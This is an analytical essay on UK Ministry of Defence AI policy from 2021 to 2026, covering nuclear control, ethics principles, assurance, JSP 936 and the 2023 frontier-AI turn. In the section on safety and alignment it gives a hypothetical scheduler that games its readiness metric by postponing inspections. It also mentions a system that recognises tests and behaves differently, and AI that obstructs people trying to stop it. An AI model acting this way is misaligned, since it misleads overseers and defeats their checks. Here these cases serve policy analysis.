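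Both effects are plausible, even from the same software. A program that sifts warning data might recognise a false alarm that tired officers would have believed. It might also raise a false alarm that officers believe because the program has nearly always been right.

The Ministry's firmest promise in this area was that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and it encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same. In Britain only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so the pledge means that no computer will make that decision. This limit does not depend on any forecast of how capable AI will become.

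The pledge does not, however, keep AI out of the systems that inform the decision. It applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves the Ministry free to use AI in early warning, communications or planning. A false alarm in September 1983 shows the risk. A Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. If he had passed it on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have had full political control of their weapons, but they would have been deciding on false information. A leader with a few minutes to decide and a confident assessment from a machine is in much the same position.

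Britain is less exposed to this danger than some other nuclear states. It carries its nuclear missiles on submarines and always keeps at least one submarine on patrol. An attack on Britain would therefore not destroy its means of responding, so a Prime Minister can wait to see whether a warning is real. States that keep many of their missiles in fixed silos are under more pressure to fire first.

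Britain's advantage depends on its submarines staying hidden. If AI became good at detecting faint traces of them in sonar data, a government might feel that it had less time. The Ministry of Defence did not raise this possibility when it discussed strategic systems, but it promised to study how AI would affect the linked fields of cyber, space and nuclear weapons.

### "Not itself a threat"

Just after the nuclear pledge, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote, "As an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat". Wallace similarly complained in his foreword that people spoke of AI "all too often" as a potential threat, but agreed that AI-enabled systems were one "in the hands of our adversaries". It seems odd that the same document raises possible existential risks from AI.

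This is less odd if the Ministry was using "threat" in a narrow sense. British officials often use "threat" for intended harm and "hazard" for unintended harm. The Integrated Review makes this distinction, giving cyberattacks as an example of a threat and extreme weather as an example of a hazard. In this sense, AI can be dangerous without being a threat, because it has no hostile intentions of its own.

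How well this works depends on which of the four meanings of AI risk the reader has in mind.

When an adversary is armed with AI, the threat is the adversary and AI is its tool. The Ministry of Defence sought to deter such attacks. If an enemy attacked Britain with AI, the ministry would consider "the way in which AI was used", as well as the harm done, in deciding how to respond.

**Failure of Britain's own systems.** This is consistent too, because a malfunction is a hazard and needs no enemy to cause it.

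The Ministry's statements conflict in practice when escalation is accidental. Deterrence works by changing an opponent's calculations, so it does little to prevent a war that neither side has chosen. The Ministry also promised to discover any "unethical or irresponsible use of AI", attribute it and respond. If officials mistook another state's malfunction for a reckless attack, their response could start the escalation that the Ministry had warned about earlier in the same chapter.

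The sentence is a poor fit for AI that escapes human control. Such a system doesn't hate anyone, but it may obstruct the people who try to stop it. It would pose many of the same problems as an adversary, but there would be no government to deter. Calling AI an "enabling technology" also assumes that it enables somebody. That was a fair description of nearly all AI in 2022, but as a general claim it takes successful alignment for granted, as the Ministry's autonomy spectrum did.

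The two statements are therefore compatible if "existential risks" meant mainly nuclear war, or new weapons of similar power, made more likely by AI, but they are hard to reconcile if the phrase also covered losing control of AI itself. The surrounding text supports the narrower reading, because the Ministry described escalation and new weapons but never a system that resists its operators. However, the first half of the sentence came from a passage about non-aligned AGI, which supports the wider reading. The Ministry may not have decided between them, since officials can agree more easily on a phrase that each can interpret differently.

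### What the phrase committed anyone to do

The Ministry undertook to "consider" these risks, which it could do without changing anything. It is fairer to judge this commitment together with the measures that accompany it, and to compare those measures with the ones in the National AI Strategy.

| | National AI Strategy, on long-term AI risk | Defence AI Strategy, on extreme and existential risks |
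|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Office for AI, as coordinator | Nobody named; the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit oversaw "risk thresholds" for AI in general |
| Deadline | Six to twelve months for horizon scanning; open-ended for work on catastrophic risks | None; an annual review and a two-year refresh covered the strategy as a whole |
| Method | A review of government expertise, closer monitoring of progress, work with researchers | War games, red teams and scenarios; studies with allies and academics |
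| Money | No sum attached to the actions | No sum attached |

The civil departments did somewhat better, mainly because they named an office and set a date for one of the tasks. Neither paper treats these risks nearly as fully as the Integrated Review treats climate change.

The UK Ministry of Defence listed its immediate priorities as better-structured data, the new Defence AI Centre, its approach to responsible use, and plans for technology and programmes. The list did not include extreme risk. The ministry made firm commitments on other matters, setting dates for its secret cloud computing and giving every command six months to respond to the strategy.

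Head Office was to check that departmental plans covered "the full range of issues" in the strategy, which in principle included existential risk. But a command responsible for supplies or recruitment would have had little reason to write about it, and nobody else was specifically responsible for doing so.

The Ministry's general rule for managing AI risk was also a poor fit for the largest dangers. The Ministry planned to reduce risks until they were "As Low as Reasonably Practical", a principle that defence already used for safety-critical equipment. Under this rule, engineers keep making a system safer until a further improvement would cost far more than it was worth. That works for a vehicle with a record of accidents and known repair costs, but nobody can confidently estimate the benefit of a precaution against an event that has never happened and could kill billions of people. The Ministry's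 remark that risk management must adapt to uncertainty suggests that it saw the difficulty, but it did not propose another rule.

This approach can be reasonably defended. In 2022 nobody had a tested way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, and a deadline for measuring it might have been meaningless. Nuclear risk already had its own officials and budgets, so the strategy did not need to create them. War games and scenarios are a sensible way to study unprecedented events. Still, the Ministry could have given one official the job of reporting on extreme risks each year, which would have cost very little and required no agreement about how likely they were.

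### The researchers' response

Outside experts noticed the gap. *The UK Defence AI Strategy* (Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, 2022), a joint response, came out the week after the Ministry's strategy. Its seven authors worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for the Governance of AI, all of which the Ministry had listed in the strategy as sources of expertise on AI ethics and safety.

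The response came from people who had commented on drafts and had been working with the Ministry on ways to reduce the risks of military AI, so they were not entirely independent critics. Their list of commitments that reflected their advice began with the sentence about extreme and existential risks. They stressed that armed forces should not think only of enemies misusing AI when they consider its dangers, and they also wanted the Ministry to consider what increasingly powerful systems might do without anyone intending it. This is a broader view of the danger than the words "not itself a threat" suggest, although the response did not mention the sentence containing them.

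It is uncertain how much of the phrase came from the centres that gave advice. The opening words came from the National AI Strategy, where the civil departments had also written of the "extreme risks" of AGI. The main addition was "existential", a word in the name of one of the centres. That makes the centres' influence plausible, though only they have described it.

Whittlestone and colleagues also wrote that it was "not clear" how the Ministry would make sure that it recognised extreme risks in practice, which might take different expertise from finding more immediate problems. An engineer skilled at testing a targeting system may have no particular insight into how two countries' systems could lead them into war. They therefore proposed an advisory panel on catastrophic risks from AI in defence, with experts in extreme risks and policy foresight, and offered to support it. The proposal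 would have given people like themselves a formal role, but it also addressed the weakness they had identified, since the Ministry had no obvious group of its own for this work.

Their other main proposal was the "three lines" model of risk management, which they described as best practice in private companies. The first line is the people who own and manage a risk, the second oversees them, and the third provides independent assurance. For an uncrewed warship, the team running the project would be responsible for the risk of the ship provoking an incident. A separate office would set limits and challenge the team's judgement, and auditors with no stake in the project would check whether both were doing their jobs.

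The Ministry's arrangements were strongest at the first line, because each command was responsible for its own AI. They were weaker against a danger such as escalation, which could arise from several commands' systems at once. The response suggested that the Ministry's ethics advisory panel could become part of the third line, with clearer accountability to people outside the department.

The paper also questioned the Ministry's repeated calls for adoption "at pace", replying that some uses of AI might need "strategic patience". It asked for red lines in advance and for an explanation of when the risks of using AI would outweigh the benefits. It also suggested that adversaries might be less likely to field unsafe systems if Britain showed how it was avoiding premature deployment in weapons and command systems. This argument is optimistic, since a rival might treat British caution as an opportunity,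 but it is stronger if the rival is rushing mainly because it expects Britain to rush.

Whittlestone and colleagues also asked the Ministry to distinguish between kinds of AI. They contrasted a simple statistical model, whose settings stay fixed after training, with a reinforcement-learning system, which learns from rewards and may keep changing once in use. The two could look alike on the Ministry's autonomy spectrum, although the second system's behaviour in a year's time is far harder to predict.

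The response did not mention AGI. This is surprising because the civil departments had used the term nine months before, and several specialists in existential risk helped write the response. They may have thought that a defence ministry would act more readily on testing, expertise and clear responsibilities. These measures would also be useful whether the first serious danger came from an unreliable weapon or from a much more capable system.

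## What the Ministry of Defence meant by safe and responsible AI

The Ministry of Defence gave its fullest account of AI safety in the 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It used "safe" fairly narrowly, to mean that its AI should not cause "inadvertent harm or danger" in use, and treated compliance with the law and with society's values as separate questions. It used "responsible" more loosely, but tied the word to a demand that a human always answer for what a system does.

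### Old rules for a new technology

The Ministry saw no need for a new system of regulation. It admitted that engineers cannot always tell how an AI system reaches a decision, which makes certification harder. But it considered this "not a new challenge", because the armed forces already manage dangerous equipment.

Inside the Ministry, the Defence Safety Authority sets and enforces safety regulations and has its own accident investigators. Defence is exempt from some British safety law, and in those cases the Ministry's policy is to achieve results at least as good as the law would require, as far as practicable.

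The legal rules come mainly from international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Armed forces must distinguish combatants from civilians, use force only for a military purpose, and avoid both unnecessary suffering and civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state must also check whether each new weapon would break international law. The Ministry applied the same rules to AI. For example, troops who fire into a crowd with a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians break the law whether or not the weapon contains AI.

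The advantage of relying on these regimes was that they already had authority and experienced staff, either of which a new regulator would have needed years to acquire. However, most of their procedures suit equipment that changes little after passing its tests, and some AI changes considerably.

### The five principles

To these rules the Ministry added five ethical principles, which apply to every use of AI and every stage of a system's life:

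- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's effects, good and bad, on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: identifiable people must be accountable for a system's results and have defined means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the people who use or oversee a system must understand it well enough for their role, and designers must make that possible.
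- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unintended harm, including discrimination caused by skewed data, and reduce it.
- Reliability: a system must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

Responsibility has the most practical force. The Ministry wrote that nobody should deploy a system without clear lines of accountability, and that the officer taking charge of it should refuse it unless satisfied that they can control it in proportion to the risk. Human-centricity is a weaker requirement than its name suggests. Teams must make the effects on people "as positive as possible" while taking account of military necessity, so the principle does not rule out killing. The Ministry also wrote that it might sometimes be unethical not to use AI.

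The Ministry did not rank the principles, and it left the team in charge to choose between them when they conflict. For example, one program for finding roadside bombs might be easy to explain, while another finds more bombs but nobody can explain how. The principle of understanding supports choosing the first, but human-centricity probably supports choosing the second.

In its summary of the principles, published the same day, RTAU wrote that systems must be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure". The Ministry's version leaves out "safe". This may just be a late edit, since the Ministry discussed safety at length elsewhere in the statement, but it fits the way the Ministry divided the work, with safety regulators responsible for safety, and separate principles and advisers for ethics.

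### The comparison with electricity

The statement also contains an argument about when to think about danger. The Ministry borrowed the description of AI as "the new electricity" from the American computer scientist Andrew Ng. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI is a general enabling technology, which is useful as part of larger systems and not for its own sake.
2. People planning a major system that will run on electricity start with the result they want. They do not start by asking whether electricity will make it unsafe.
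3. They deal with electrical dangers methodically during design, manufacture, use and disposal. If necessary, they change how the system operates or pay for more research.
4. Defence has processes that can deal with the dangers of AI in the same way.
5. AI advances too quickly for anyone to draw good limits at the start.

The Ministry concluded that planners should begin with ambition and leave safety to these processes, because early limits "would risk being arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". It noted that AI and electricity differ in important ways but did not list them.

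A system that keeps learning after deployment is a hard test of the claim that existing processes can cope. For example, a sonar program on a minehunter might retrain itself every night on the day's detections. Engineers test it in port in January, and it performs well. By June, after five months over flat sand, it has become excellent at finding mines there. If the ship then moved to a rocky strait, the program would miss mines that it would have found in January, because it has partly lost its ability to recognise mines among rocks. The January test results would no longer apply, even though nobody had altered the design and no part had worn out.

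The physical laws governing electricity do not change in this way, so engineers could work out a safe cable thickness once and put it in a rule book. British engineers issued their first wiring rules in 1882, only a few years after electric lamps became practical, so the history of electricity is poor evidence against early limits.

A sensible early limit for the sonar program would be to forbid the use of a retrained version until somebody had tested it. This would constrain designers, as safety rules usually do, but it would not be arbitrary, because they know the reason for it from the start. It would also not become outdated quickly, because it applies to any method of learning.

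The Ministry's argument is much stronger against bans on whole categories of use. Forbidding AI in minehunting would have sent sailors back into minefields to avoid a fault that engineers can control. The Ministry also set early limits of its own when it thought the stakes were high enough, insisting on human political control of nuclear weapons and human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

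### Human involvement and the missile problem

The Ministry called the second of these limits "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean that a person supervises the weapon in real time, or that people set the bounds within which it operates. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), also from the Ministry, later explained involvement more fully as all the points in a system's life at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit it. Designers, testers and commanders therefore count as well as the operator.

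The hard case in the 2022 statement is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. Its crew may be too slow to respond. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound near sea level covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If the ship's radar first detects it 30 kilometres away, the crew must recognise it, decide and fire, and the interceptor must reach it, all in less than 18 seconds.

People therefore have to exercise control beforehand. Engineers might program the system to fire only at objects approaching at more than 1,000 metres a second. An airliner flies at about 250 metres a second, so the system would not fire at one even if it headed straight for the ship. The captain would decide when to switch on automatic fire, in which directions and out to what range, and the computer would act alone within those limits.

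This is real control, because speed clearly distinguishes a missile from an airliner. But nobody can correct a badly chosen limit during the 18 seconds. If a friendly ship's missile crossed the area fast enough on the wrong course, the system might fire at it.

Preset limits work much less well for a drone searching a town for armed men. A commander can restrict the drone to certain streets and a certain hour, but no simple measurement separates a fighter from a civilian carrying a pipe. The Ministry recognised this in 2024, when it wrote that combat at sea and high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. But it set no minimum for any of these settings, so the phrase rules out very little until someone applies it to a particular weapon.

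GCHQ had an easier problem in its ethics paper of February 2021. An intelligence agency mainly needs AI to help analysts search large amounts of data, where the obvious dangers are biased results and intrusion on privacy. An analyst usually has time to check a result before anybody acts on it. The Ministry had to write one set of principles for both this kind of work and weapons that fire in seconds, which helps explain why the principles are so general.

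### Assurance and the demands on suppliers

In its policy statement, the Ministry of Defence described AI as broadly familiar to its safety experts. In the strategy published alongside it, the Ministry wrote that AI presented "fundamentally different testing and assurance challenges" from traditional equipment and software, and called this a significant risk to its objectives. Both statements can be true if the institutions were adequate but their methods were not, but people who read only the policy statement would have underestimated the difficulty.

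The Ministry of Defence planned a new framework for testing, certifying and regulating AI. Four bodies were to write it: Head Office, the Defence AI Centre, the Defence Safety Authority and Defence Equipment & Support, which buys the armed forces' equipment. The framework would cover the people in a human-machine team as well as the software. The Ministry also planned to test more systems in simulation, where failures would not hurt anyone.

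The framework was to follow the principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (the Ministry wrote "practical"). This means weighing the burden of each precaution against the risk it removes. The principle goes back in English law to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mining accident.

The Ministry of Defence promised to test AI systems throughout their lives, because they might "continue to learn and adapt" after deployment. Suppose, for example, that engineers expect a self-driving army lorry to have one serious accident in every 100,000 hours. They should fit a second sensor if it costs £2,000 and halves that rate, but they can reasonably leave out a third that costs £2 million and reduces the rate by another 1%. Both judgements depend on the original estimate, which gradually becomes inaccurate if the lorry's software keeps learning.

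The ministry also hoped to deliver some algorithms within hours, while insisting that there must be no "race to the bottom" in which states pursued capability without safeguards. Thorough testing within hours is possible for a small change to a well-understood program, but much harder for a new model with undiscovered weaknesses.

The Ministry therefore expected suppliers to disclose the limitations of their products and their own uncertainty about them, and to stay accountable for a system throughout its life. It also expected them to "actively pursue and engage with cutting-edge research on technical AI safety", along with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and mathematical methods of verification. This is one of the most forward-looking passages in the strategy, but it had little force because the Ministry presented these points as principles for future codes of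 conduct, which it would "explore opportunities" to develop with industry and universities.

### Where this kind of safety meets alignment

The Ministry considered a system reliable if it fulfilled its intended design and performed as expected. A reliable system can still be misaligned, because its design may contain the wrong goal.

A program that schedules maintenance for army vehicles might be rewarded for the share of vehicles recorded as ready for use. It could then learn to postpone inspections, because a vehicle that nobody has inspected has no recorded faults. The program could run without crashing, resist hackers and pass any test that measured recorded readiness, and the army would discover the faults only when the vehicles broke down.

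The Ministry's approach partly addressed this. Its list of challenges included "unintended consequences and incentives", and its principle of understanding required the Ministry to verify that systems work as intended. A tester who inspected the vehicles directly would catch the fault. Suppliers were also supposed to follow technical AI safety, a field that includes research on alignment.

The overlap is smaller for more capable systems. Testers observe how a system behaves in a sample of situations and infer how it will behave in others. This inference is sound for a lorry, but it may fail for a system that can recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. The Ministry did not discuss this possibility in its 2022 statement, even though the strategy mentioned existential risks. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that officials were considering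 a refresh of the 2022 approach by December 2025. Panel members told them that a new version should recognise developments pointing towards AGI, and what these might mean for assurance and human control.

### Who made the principles, and who could challenge them

The consultation involved more than 100 experts over 18 months. RTAU said that it sought out critics of defence, and that experts from universities, industry and defence wrote scenarios of future military AI together and then discussed how the government should respond. The Ministry of Defence said it also tested the draft principles on hypothetical uses of AI and on the typical life cycle of a defence system.

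The Ministry set up the AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, and it was the part of this process meant to last. The panel could give advice but not make decisions. When the statement came out, it had met three times and had fifteen members, including its chair, Laurence Lee. Five were the Ministry's own officials or officers, and most of the others were academics.

The Ministry also stated that the panel had played no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. This was a large omission, because the Ministry had appointed a well-known specialist in autonomous weapons, Richard Moyes, to the panel. Moyes runs Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons and takes its name from the rule on weapons reviews.

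Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, senior judges must approve GCHQ's warrants for intercepting communications, and they can refuse. The Ministry's panel had no comparable power, although the judges' role is a legal check on surveillance and does not cover every ethical question about AI.

In 2024 the Ministry of Defence argued that the panel's terms of reference already covered autonomous weapons, because they extended to "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks" for ethical AI. In practice the panel's work was more modest. It reviewed some draft policy, but the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record that at the May meeting officials presented their work on carrying out a new directive "rather than taking feedback on the text". The panel did not meet between February and December 2025, and the ministry recorded that members wanted to meet more often.

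### "Proceed with Caution" and the reply

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems carried out the most thorough outside examination of the Ministry's position. It published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, and the government replied in February 2024. The Ministry of Defence agreed with much of the report and said that the title "mirrors" its own approach. It accepted that operators need proper training and that accountability can never pass to a machine, but its sharpest disagreement with the committee was about definitions.

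The committee wanted an official definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon, and suggested defining it as a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. The Ministry refused. It feared that campaigners and other governments would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons, and that hostile states would ignore the treaty. It also objected that such a definition is based on what a system could do, without taking into account the controls people place on it.

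The missile defence described earlier shows why the Ministry was worried. After the captain switches on automatic fire, the system needs no further human action, so it might well fall under the committee's definition, although few people would want to ban it. But in 2022 the Ministry had promised that Britain would not develop "fully autonomous weapon systems", and unless it explains what these are, Parliament cannot check whether it has kept the promise. The Ministry could have proposed a narrower definition that left out missile defences.

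The committee asked the government to show Parliament that its legal reviews worked for weapons that keep learning, and to set thresholds for when such weapons need a new review. The Ministry replied that another review would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon, and that its procedures would have to adapt to learning systems, but it gave no threshold. A weapon could change greatly through many small updates even if none of them was material on its own.

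The committee also doubted whether anyone could test an autonomous weapon against every situation it might encounter, and asked for standards on data, transparency and how people and machines work together. The Ministry promised to review its standards and update them where necessary. When the committee proposed an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control, the Ministry repeated its narrower pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human political control.

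The peers were blunter about the government's claim that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, saying they had "not found this yet to be the case". On this point the Ministry conceded that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the ethics panel's minutes, membership and terms of reference.

### The binding rules: JSP 936

The Ministry also told the committee that it would soon publish detailed rules. These are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, an internal rule book for the whole of defence. In it, "must" marks compulsory requirements and "should" marks recommended practice. It binds the Ministry's staff, and suppliers only through their contracts, but it is not a law.

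The first addition was a clearer chain of responsibility. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. All of them had appointed an officer by late 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

Every use of AI covered by the rules must also have a risk rating based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The lowest-rated projects can stay with the organisation running them. The riskiest go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. If severe harm is occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", staff must halt the system safely until they can manage the danger. This duty goes considerably further than the Ministry's 2022 promise, which was only to consider extreme risks, although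 JSP 936 does not define "catastrophic".

The rules for learning systems are more specific than anything in the 2022 papers. After an update, engineers must test old abilities as well as new ones, partly to detect "catastrophic forgetting", the fault in the imaginary sonar program. Staff must also monitor whether a system is still working in the conditions it was approved for. A minehunter's crew would therefore have to notice that they had moved from a sandy seabed to a rocky one before they trusted the program there.

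JSP 936 also weakens the conclusion the Ministry drew from its comparison with electricity. Teams must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and must not adopt AI where they cannot get enough assurance for the risk involved. The Ministry kept its older view in the cover note, where it declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does.

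Large language models, which the main text of the 2022 strategy did not mention, now appear by name. The UK Ministry of Defence applied the rules to their use in personnel work but exempted common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, where their output carries little risk. It also warned that believable but false output from such models could lead people to make poor decisions.

A project can fall short of the requirements without breaking the rules. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Part 2, which contains the guidance on assessing ethical risk, was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an ethics tool developed with the Ministry's laboratory. Outsiders therefore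 could not see how officials decide whether a risk is severe or moderate. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) also reports practical difficulties in applying the directive.

The version of JSP 936 Part 1 in force in October 2026 appears to be V1.1, dated November 2024. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells written after March 2026, still describes JSP 936 as the main framework for the responsible use of AI in British defence. The Ministry undertook to review the document at least every two years, so the next review is due by November 2026.

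## Did the security documents help bring about the 2023 turn?

The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy and policy statement in June 2022. Within eighteen months, ministers elsewhere in government had hosted a summit on the dangers of the most capable AI models and set up an institute to test them. The timing is consistent with the claim that treating AI as a security matter helped lead to these steps, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several public warnings from scientists came in between and could also explain them.

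### What happened in 2023

Most of the decisions came from Downing Street and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister since October 2022, created DSIT in February 2023.

- 13 March: ministers updated the Integrated Review. In the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023) they promised a task force of government and industry experts on foundation models.
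- 29 March: DSIT published a white paper, which is a formal statement of proposed policy. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), it asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI and proposed no new law at first.
- 24 April: ministers gave the Foundation Model Taskforce its first £100 million, which they announced in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.
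- 24 May: Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Downing Street's account of the meeting listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".
- June: Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce.
- Late October: DSIT and the Government Office for Science published papers on the risks of "frontier AI", the official term for the most capable general-purpose models.
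- 1–2 November: at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce.

AI was a small part of the Integrated Review Refresh. The Refresh responded mainly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to what it called China's "epoch-defining" challenge, and gave defence another £5 billion over two years. It named AI as one of five priority technologies, alongside semiconductors, quantum technologies, future telecommunications and engineering biology.

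The taskforce was first meant to build British AI capability and spread the use of AI, rather than to work on safety. In March the UK government wanted it to advance "sovereign capability", meaning models and expertise under British control. In April the government planned to spend the taskforce's money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that people and businesses would then adopt AI with confidence. Neither announcement mentioned AI escaping human control.

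The tone had changed by June. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak said that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely, and Hogarth linked his new job to the coming summit. By September ministers had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth was reporting mostly on recruiting researchers to test models for dangerous abilities. The turn therefore came roughly between late April and June, some weeks after ministers created the taskforce.

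### The argument in four premises

The case for the security papers as a cause runs as follows:

1. In 2021 and 2022 they made it possible to discuss catastrophic AI risk in official security language.
2. They led the government to create offices, employ staff and make contacts.
3. Ministers and officials drew on that language and those people in 2023.
4. Without them, the turn would have come later, or been weaker or different.

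The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If a reader gave each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%.

The answer also depends on which papers count as security documents. The Integrated Review committed the whole government, while the Defence AI Strategy committed only the Ministry of Defence. The National AI Strategy was a civil document, so any influence it had supports a rival explanation, even though it also called AI a security issue.

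### Catastrophic risk in official language

Officials wrote about catastrophic AI risk in the March 2023 white paper. In a box about a proposed central team for assessing risk, they said the team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as biosecurity risks from AI and "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence".

The government did little to develop the point. It illustrated the dangers of AI with six imaginary cases, including a fake pornographic video, a biased credit check and a phishing campaign, but none involved a catastrophe. It mentioned existential risk and immediately added that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". It also considered specific regulation of foundation models "premature", although it suggested that developers might one day have to report on models above a certain size.

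It is hard to say what evidence would refute a premise about what officials felt able to write. One sentence in a box is enough to confirm it, but if the white paper had not mentioned the subject at all, a defender could reply that officials had permission to raise it and had not yet done so.

A stricter version of the claim is that the security papers made the 2023 turn possible. If so, officials writing about catastrophe that year should have cited the papers, borrowed their distinctive wording, or written things that nobody in government could have written before.

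The citations do not support the claim that the security documents helped bring about the 2023 turn. The UK government mentioned the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement in the white paper, but only to explain that defence had its own ethical principles. It cited nothing from the ministry in the passage on existential risk.

The origin of the wording is unclear. The Ministry had written of "existential" risks and the civil departments' National AI Strategy had mentioned AGI, so an official could have combined the two. But outside researchers had used both terms together for years, and an official could just as easily have taken the whole phrase from them.

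The subject was not new to government either. Boris Johnson had joked about "pink-eyed terminators" at the United Nations in 2019. The Ministry deserves some credit for using the word "existential" in a serious document about war, but by then the civil departments had already written seriously about AGI.

The Integrated Review Refresh is a better test than the white paper, because it was the government's main security document of 2023 and the Ministry of Defence helped produce it. If the Ministry had made existential AI risk a normal part of security language, the phrase should have reappeared there. Instead, the UK government wrote of the "existential threats posed by climate change and biodiversity loss", much as it had in 2021. It described the danger from AI and other advancing technologies as a greater ability to harm countries and people remotely, which assumes a human attacker.

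The Refresh also set a new long-term goal of preventing miscalculation and escalation between major powers. The Ministry had warned in 2022 that AI could cause both. The UK government discussed cyberspace, space and "dual-use and other new technologies" when setting out the goal, but did not mention AI by name.

In October 2023, the Government Office for Science wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI that was misaligned or poorly controlled, though many experts thought this very unlikely. In 2022, the Ministry had called AI an enabling technology and "not itself a threat". The defence papers had supplied very little of the language about losing control of AI that ministers needed for the summit.

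### What the security papers built

The Integrated Review led to new institutions. After it came out, Johnson set up the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of ministers under the Prime Minister, and an Office for Science and Technology Strategy to support it. The Refresh described the council as one of the "structural foundations" the government had laid since 2021. DSIT later absorbed the office, and the Technology Secretary gained a permanent seat on the National Security Council.

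The department that ran the taskforce and the summit did develop from these bodies. But the bodies existed to give Britain an advantage in science and technology. That purpose did not require them to consider catastrophic risk, although they gave ministers a place to discuss it once ministers wanted to.

The UK government wrote that it had also responded to the Review by moving the National Security Risk Assessment from a fixed two-year cycle to continuous revision. Officials now looked further ahead, considered several scenarios for each risk and separated sudden "acute" risks from slow "chronic" ones. The new National Risk Register, published in August 2023, included AI among the chronic risks.

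That is probably the clearest route from a 2021 security paper to a 2023 statement about AI risk, but its effect was modest. The register reflected a concern that ministers had already announced in May and June. "Chronic" is also an odd label for an AI catastrophe. The government defined chronic risks as challenges that "gradually erode" parts of the economy, society or national security. Disinformation fits that description well, but a model that helps someone release a pathogen could do its damage in a few days.

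The Defence AI Strategy produced fewer institutions useful for this purpose. The Defence AI Centre and the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit stayed in the Ministry of Defence, and neither joined the taskforce.

The best evidence that the papers had not led to much technical expertise in government is in the taskforce's first progress report, from September 2023. Hogarth wrote that DSIT had employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he became chair. He had to recruit from universities and companies.

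### What ministers drew on in 2023

The references in the spring documents show which earlier work officials thought relevant.

| 2023 document | Earlier papers mentioned | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Review Refresh | The 2021 Review, the Defence Command Paper and the National AI Strategy | To show continuity and list supporting strategies |
| AI white paper | The National AI Strategy | To restate the aim of regulating AI while supporting innovation |
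| AI white paper | The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement | To recognise separate rules for military AI |
| AI white paper | The Refresh | To give the origin of the taskforce |
| Taskforce announcement | The Refresh and the white paper | To explain how the new funding fitted in |

The Defence AI Strategy does not appear in any of these places. Ministers did not claim the Refresh's list of strategies was complete, so one omission would mean little. Still, the list includes several papers newer than the Defence AI Strategy, and ministers named the equivalent defence strategy for space elsewhere in the Refresh.

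The reference to the 2022 policy statement also suggests that the security documents did not influence the 2023 turn. The government wrote that the statement determined its approach to military AI, and that it would consider whether regulators in areas such as national security needed exemptions from the new framework. Officials were keeping defence AI separate from civil AI, where the important events of 2023 took place.

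Personnel are stronger evidence of a link than citations. John Bew, who led the writing of the 2021 Review, stayed in Downing Street under Johnson's successors and led work on the Refresh, which first announced the taskforce. This does not show that he proposed the taskforce, and the Refresh had many contributors.

Sunak's two representatives for the summit were Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the research agency ARIA, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, a serving deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office.

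Security officials clearly helped carry out the 2023 turn. But they had been advising governments since long before 2021, and a Prime Minister who wanted to know whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon would have consulted them even without the security papers. Their involvement therefore shows that the agencies mattered, but not that the papers did.

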